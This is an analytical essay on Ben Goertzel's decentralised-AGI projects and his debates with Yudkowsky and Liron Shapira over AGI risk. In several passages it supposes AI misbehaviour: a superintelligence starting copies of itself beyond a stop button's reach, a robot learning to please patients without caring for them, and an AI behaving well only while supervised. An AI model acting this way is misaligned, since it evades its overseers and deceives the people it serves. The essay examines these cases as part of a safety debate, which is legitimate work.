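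In September 2026, a thief attacked the bridges that carry the projects' tokens between blockchains. A bridge typically locks up tokens on one chain and issues equivalents on another. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reported that the thief took 8.7 million FET and created 900 million counterfeit AGIX, nearly as many as the billion in the original supply. The security firm PeckShield counted only 260 million counterfeit AGIX. The counterfeits' prices collapsed, and the thief made about $2.25 million, mostly from the genuine FET. Most of the signing keys, which authorise transfers, had still not been changed when Toon's article appeared.

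The thief had got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure, according to Rekt, and the bridge accepted the new tokens because their signatures were valid. The attack was on the money side of the network, so we can't tell from it whether the AI side is any safer. Still, Goertzel warns that criminals can always get at the few people who control a centralised AGI, so it is awkward for him that one break-in was enough to counterfeit his own network's currency.

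### From marketplace to AGI infrastructure

The 2017 press release presented SingularityNET as a marketplace where anyone could make money from AI. The pitch had changed by November 2025. At Web Summit in Lisbon that month, the ASI Alliance announced an early version of Hyperon, Goertzel's AGI software, and a developers' version of ASI:Chain, a new blockchain meant to connect huge numbers of AI agents.

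ASI:Chain is supposed to let complex AI programs run on the blockchain itself. Goertzel told Web3 CMO Stories that the original network had "sort of hacked it" by running the AI in one container and the blockchain software in another. Developers write the new chain's AI programs in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, which also serves for smart contracts, the programs that a blockchain executes automatically. The chain divides its work among sub-networks that can each use different rules for agreeing on new entries. By contrast, Goertzel said, most rival projects adjust an open model from a big technology company and let people pay for it in tokens.

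Goertzel changed his emphasis more than his aim, since he had wanted a society of AI minds from the beginning. But even a regular listener could miss the connection. The futurist David Wood, who had heard Goertzel speak many times, wrote in Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025) that an important piece of the vision became clear to him only at a talk on ASI:Chain that October.

The infrastructure is still young. In November 2025 Goertzel expected a full-scale test network early in 2026. *ASI Alliance Chain Launch* (Noda, 2026), an enthusiastic post on a blockchain company's blog, still described the chain as a developers' network in March. It also said the alliance's cloud service was processing real workloads. This is evidence of customers for computing power, but selling computing power is a more ordinary business than running a network of AIs that hire one another.

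### Chips, votes and recalls

Training the largest models takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, usually in data centres that one company controls. Goertzel argues that this doesn't rule out decentralised AGI. He told Info-Tech Research Group that nuclear weapons need a rare material, whereas AGI needs only computers, networks and electricity, which are widespread. He added that nobody could monopolise the chips, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had undermined the idea that only five companies could ever afford to build AGI.

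DeepSeek's success shows that more companies can compete, but it is a single company training models on its own machines, so its success doesn't show that tens of thousands of strangers could train a frontier model together. Goertzel answers this objection better when he argues that language models waste computing power and that a different design could need much less. If Hyperon works as he hopes, the objection is much weaker. If it does not, a decentralised network will depend on models that large labs have trained, as his OmegaClaw prototype already does for much of its ability.

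Goertzel conceded to Info-Tech Research Group that many organisations supposedly run by their token holders are fake democracies, because two founders own most of the tokens. SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance also work by one token, one vote, which he called "not the kind of democracy you want" for guiding an AGI. For example, the core team and the foundation together had 26% of the tokens in SingularityNET's original division. If they had voted together, their opponents would have needed more than a third of the remaining tokens to outvote them.

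Goertzel plans a separate network for guiding AGI, which would run on top of the token-based one and give each human one vote. He admits that it would be worse at raising money. It would also have to verify that each voter is a different living person without relying on a central registrar. Large token holders could still influence the underlying network. A DL News interview about ASI:Chain lists delegated proof of stake among the chain's democratic mechanisms. Under that system, token holders elect the operators who add new blocks, and people with more tokens have more votes.

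Working without a central organiser proved hard even at Goertzel's own summit on beneficial AGI, held in Istanbul in October 2025. Attendees were supposed to arrange part of the last day themselves, but the app for proposing sessions mixed up the time zones, and the organisers fell back on a sheet of paper near the reception desk. "Decentralisation is hard!" Wood concluded. This is a small example, and the organisers had allowed only half a day. A similar event in Panama the year before had two full days, and attendees remembered it fondly.

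The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can recall an open system once it is released. Goertzel accepts that bad actors could take it, but he told Web3 CMO Stories that holding back also does harm. He noted that physicists publish research that could help somebody build a bomb, and that the worst has not happened. His own remark about nuclear weapons weakens this comparison. Published physics is fairly safe because a bomb also needs material that is very hard to get, while a copied AGI would need only computers.

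The DL News interview describes two safeguards for ASI:Chain, checking what code will do before it runs and delaying changes. Checking code in advance suits a payment program because programmers can specify exactly what it should do. Nobody can yet specify a harmless AGI as exactly, and neither safeguard would apply to a copy running elsewhere. Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group that no theory can determine whether people should trust a few powerful leaders more than a global network.

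## How dangerous does he think AGI is, and why does he expect it to be kind?

Goertzel believes that AGI could kill everyone. He said so in print in 2010 and agreed with Shapira about it in 2026. But he says no one has shown that this is likely, and he thinks giving up on AGI would be riskier than building it.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2000, when Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind. Goertzel recalled in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky urged the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about its safety. The two stayed on friendly terms. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute.

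By 2010 some of the Singularity Institute's followers were telling Goertzel they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One compared building AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered on 29 October 2010 with an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which is also on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety, or something close to one, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

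Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it. This is known as a hard takeoff.
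- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly for people unless the AGI's design was provably friendly from the start.

He agreed that the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises. He found the point about random minds plausible but not convincing. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but could not estimate the odds, and he expected gradual progress up to the level of a very intelligent person. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff would go well if the AGI seemed friendly beforehand.

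This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doom is nearly certain. It doesn't show that doom is unlikely, because he said only that he didn't know about the last and most important premise. His point about human values is also weaker than it looks, because although they have changed a great deal, they have always done so among creatures with the same biology.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof needs a precise goal, and nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like "friendliness" into one. He thought GOLEM, a design he had sketched, might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power. He still distrusts the idea, and in May 2024 he answered a paper on guaranteed-safe AI with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

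He wanted to experiment rather than wait for a theory, because AGI could cure diseases. He wrote that anyone who avoided creating it out of speculative worry was "killing my grandma". Researchers would build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technology in check.

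### Raising an AGI like a child

Ten years later, in the 2020 clip *Sophia is not AGI*, Goertzel gave a similar answer to a much larger audience. He told Fridman that he was an optimist by nature but had to assign a "non-zero probability" to nasty outcomes. He said nobody can know what something ten times as smart as a person will do, just as his dog can't predict what he will do tomorrow.

The best safeguard Goertzel could think of was to raise an AGI the way parents raise children. Early AGIs would live in robots that worked as nurses, teaching assistants and household helpers. By doing kind things alongside people, they would pick up an intuitive sense of kindness and generalise from it as they became more intelligent. A humanlike body might help. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel agreed with Chace that humanoid machines of about human intelligence should be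 easier to fit into society, and that their ethics should be easier to frame.

Goertzel never properly tested this idea with the robots. He told Fridman that "the robot is always broken", and that he had set aside many of his hopes for AGI in robots while he struggled to make Sophia hold a conversation. Sophia had to chat about sports, the weather or whatever conference it was attending, whereas he would have preferred a "robo toddler" that talked only about what it could see. He and Hanson Robotics were discussing medical robots in 2020 but had not started a project.

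If patients reward a nursing robot with smiles and praise, it might also learn to please them without caring what happens to them, and for a long time nobody could tell the difference. Goertzel told the Lex Fridman Podcast that an AGI with nothing like pain would be "fundamentally healthier and more benevolent" than people. It might be healthier, but it would lack the experience of pain, which helps children understand suffering when they see somebody hurt.

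### Why he expects kindness

Goertzel tends to conflate three claims: that people can train compassion into an AGI, that decentralised control makes a good outcome more likely, and that greater intelligence itself tends towards compassion. Any of them could be true without the others, and the evidence differs greatly between them.

His argument about training has the most evidence. In the 2025 essay he pointed out that developers can use training to influence how language models behave, which suggests that AIs can learn values. The evidence shows that training changes what a model does, but a developer could use the same methods to make a model cruel, and good behaviour under supervision may not last once nobody can supervise. His argument would be much weaker if AIs with long records of caring work harmed people as soon as they had something to gain and thought nobody would notice.

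He argued for decentralised control in the same essay, saying that an AGI with thousands or millions of contributors is less likely to have a narrow, destructive goal. He called this "technically safer", by analogy with open-source software. Open software is often safer because many people can read the code and repair faults after release. But someone reading the code may not be able to see a bad goal inside a neural network, and a superintelligence might not allow the repair. It would count against his argument if open networks of AI agents turned out to cause as much harm as closed systems of similar ability.

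Goertzel told Shapira that after superintelligence, many AIs would probably join into a "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky once invented for him, meaning something between a society and a single mind. He expects the AIs to cooperate because agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that compete and hide things. This may be right about how they would treat each other, but it gives them no reason to include people, who would have little to contribute. Goertzel conceded that there could be a "malevolent mindplex" too.

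Goertzel supports the claim about intelligence mainly by comparing animals. In 2025 he wrote that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be warmer, and that humans can feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals can. But mammals also nurse their young, so they may have evolved warmth for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Goertzel also gave Fridman an evolutionary explanation, saying that natural selection had worked on both individuals and groups and left people with a mixture of selfishness and altruism. He mentioned ant colonies and beehives, and ants cooperate very well without being clever. An AGI would have no such evolutionary history unless its designers imitated it.

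His evidence from language models doesn't support the claim either. The more easily developers can train different values into equally capable models, the less those values can depend on the models' intelligence. He would need to show that AIs become kinder as they become more capable, even when nobody trains them to be kind.

### The debate with Shapira

Goertzel defended all of this at length on Doom Debates in May 2026. He and Shapira both expected AGI around 2029, superintelligence soon afterwards, and machines with the power to kill everyone. Goertzel thought even an AI less intelligent than people could do it, for example if somebody connected a coding assistant to American military systems and a fault gave it control of the weapons.

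Shapira asks every guest for a "P(doom)", the probability of catastrophe. Goertzel answered "π percent", because pi is a very nice number. He was mocking the question, which he thinks nobody can answer rationally. He did say that 0.0001% felt too low for the risk of human extinction even without AGI, given nuclear weapons and the people in charge of them.

Goertzel's refusal to give a number is reasonable, but he also says that the right sort of AGI would reduce the total risk to humanity by protecting people from war and other technologies. To know that, he would need at least a rough idea of how the danger with AGI compares with the danger without it.

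#### Intelligence and goals

The longest disagreement was about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could in principle devote itself to curing disease or to making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis leaves open how likely either is. It is a reply to people who assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realize that it ought to be good.

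Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, "a very dishonest and misleading idea", though he allowed that it might be true in principle. He objected that it doesn't show what people are likely to build. He argued that goals in a real mind are interwoven with everything else rather than added on top, so some combinations of goals and intelligence will be far more common than others. He also argued that nobody will build a mind at random. He said a random child might not love him, but his own children aren't random, because he raised them.

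Shapira broke this into separate questions. Could a superintelligent AI with terrible goals exist? Are such AIs common among all possible ones? Will people build one? Goertzel said that one probably could exist, that he was unsure how common they were, and that the question to care about is what people will build. Shapira agreed.

So Goertzel more or less accepts the thesis he calls dishonest. He is right that it can't show that doom is likely, but it does count against his own hope that intelligence will bring compassion. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty", but admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't "quite managed to yet".

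He did have a mathematical argument that an AGI that is already compassionate and has the right design will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. The argument uses fixed-point theorems. Let *x* be an AGI's values and *f* be one round of self-modification. If *f*(*x*) = *x*, the round leaves the AGI's values unchanged, and *x* is a fixed point. A fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which such an *x* must exist.

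Cruel values could also be a fixed point. This is part of what worries Shapira, who accepts that goals tend to become stable in the end. The argument also works best for very powerful systems. A superintelligence could simulate the effects of a change to its code before making it, but an AGI only about as intelligent as a person could not do this nearly as well. Goertzel said he had no proof for that early stage, which he also considers the most dangerous.

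#### One game board

Shapira's own argument starts from competition. He expects AIs to get better at achieving the outcomes they want as quickly as computer chips have improved. Faster chips don't have to hurt anybody, but "we live on the same game board", he said, so one agent may be able to achieve its goal only by stopping another from achieving its own.

Goertzel called this a "very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He thinks optimising, competing and piling up resources are human habits that a superintelligence would leave behind. He prefers open-ended intelligence, which he had discussed in *Superintelligence*, a 2015 response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this view, a mind is a living system with two drives, to preserve itself and to grow into something new.

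When Shapira pressed him, he accepted that such a system would keep getting better at achieving goals along the way, but said it wouldn't care much about them. He compared this to playing freeze tag with his five-year-old daughter and her friends. He could beat them all, but that doesn't sum up what he has achieved in life.

The comparison shows that a powerful agent need not use its power to win. But Goertzel goes easy on the children because he loves one of them and means the others no harm, and he still has to show that an AGI would feel anything similar. An AI could also be dangerous without caring about winning. If it wanted to grow into something new, it might need energy and materials that people need too. Shapira's argument is also incomplete, because it shows that conflict is possible but not that it would be fatal. People with conflicting goals often bargain, though a superintelligence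 might have little reason to bargain with people.

#### How hard is it to make an AGI kind?

Goertzel thinks it is "not that hard" to raise a warm and loving child. He has five children, and he said the three who are adults are pretty nice people. He thinks building a compassionate AGI would be a major engineering job, like building a bridge, and that it would be harder to fund a project that put human benefit ahead of profit and national security.

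Shapira objected that nobody can tell how much of the children's compassion was innate. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was. He said an AGI's designers would have to supply that capacity by making compassion one of the AGI's top-level goals and designing it to try to understand itself and others. This is a large concession, because parents never have to design a child's capacity for compassion, so their success isn't evidence that engineers could. OmegaClaw, his prototype assistant, did not have such a goal system yet, but he expected to add one by the end of the summer.

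Shapira then asked when Goertzel would start giving up some capability to get better alignment. Goertzel said his projects had not reached that point. OmegaClaw sometimes misunderstood its users and did "the wrong dumb thing", but it was too weak to be dangerous, and he expected to learn how to manage such failures by working with it. He would have preferred a theory and had spent much of the previous year looking for one. He found, as Yudkowsky's institute had, that the mathematics worked well for machines with almost unlimited computing power but was little help in understanding the ones people can build.

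In the 22 May livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira replied that people who plan to fix problems as they appear assume they will always be able to stop the AI. Today's coding assistants have a stop button, but a more capable AI might start copies of itself that the button can't stop. Goertzel has no good answer to this, and OmegaClaw makes the problem a practical one, since he said it is interesting partly because it's connected to the internet.

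But Shapira also went further than his evidence. He said that because nobody has the mathematics to guarantee good goals, the AI will "probably" end up with bad ones. Goertzel had already objected in 2010 to this kind of inference, which treats a danger as likely because nobody can rule it out. Neither of them has shown whether the danger is likely.

### Pauses and regulation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Goertzel opposed it, telling the news agency AFP in May that such models could not become human-level AGI, and that banning them for spreading misinformation made no more sense than banning the internet. The models of late 2026 have made the first reason much harder to rely on.

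He returned to regulation on Machine Learning Street Talk in October 2024, when California legislators had been working on several AI bills. The notes for that part of the episode list computer scientist Sara Hooker's paper on the limits of compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to a model once its training has used a certain amount of computing power. An interview on The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella's podcast about what might come after humanity, is titled "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good".

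In his 1 October 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Goertzel explained the harm he had in mind. He thought fear would either drive AGI research underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous people, or lead to rules that gave control to a small elite. He was also worried about the years before superintelligence. If automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, countries that can't afford a basic income could face terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and an early AGI would develop amid that turmoil.

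He accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader objected under the essay that Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim, about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. Goertzel also thinks current techniques are a poor basis for a moral agent, and he is designing Hyperon to be different, so he could have accepted much of their case against today's large labs and argued only about his own project.

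Instead he wants everyone to go faster. Shapira asked him to imagine a dial that would halve the time to every research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway, and "it'll all just happen faster". If he is wrong about who is ahead, he would be bringing forward the outcome he fears most. Even if he is right, he would have half as long for the experiments that are supposed to make AGI safe. He describes himself as closer to "d/acc", a movement to speed up decentralised and defensive technology in particular, so he doesn't favour every kind of acceleration. But he has shown no interest in slowing down, as his attack on Amodei's essay made clear.

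He prefers to influence AGI by bringing people together. He described his Istanbul summit as a chance for people from around the world to work out how to nudge AGI in a good direction, but admitted that "tremendous social and economic forces" were working against them. A summit can spread ideas about safe design, but it can't make companies or governments adopt them.

### Is he more worried than he used to be?

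Goertzel's stated level of concern has hardly changed since 2010, when he accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), his exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, starts from the shared view that humans are "on a risky course in general". Goertzel gave Fridman his "non-zero probability" in 2020, and in 2025 he wrote that nobody could be certain AGI would not cause extinction. Since at least 2010, he has worried more about nasty people with early AGIs than about runaway machines.

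He has become more definite about how fast an AGI would improve. In 2010 he could not put odds on a hard takeoff. By 2026 he expected an AGI to become significantly superhuman within six months to a year, and far more intelligent than that a year or two later. He thought it might slow its own upgrades out of caution, as a person would if operating on their own brain, unless rival governments were racing to upgrade their AGIs.

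This undermines the plan in Goertzel's 2010 essay, which was for researchers to study early AGIs and for humanity to choose the next step together, possibly a pause. Six months is very little time for that. He also told Shapira that a benevolent, democratic world government setting the pace of AGI was a pleasant science fiction idea, but that he couldn't see it happening in the next few years. Instead, he saw a choice between many groups around the world each having their own human-level AGI and a few powerful leaders each having one.
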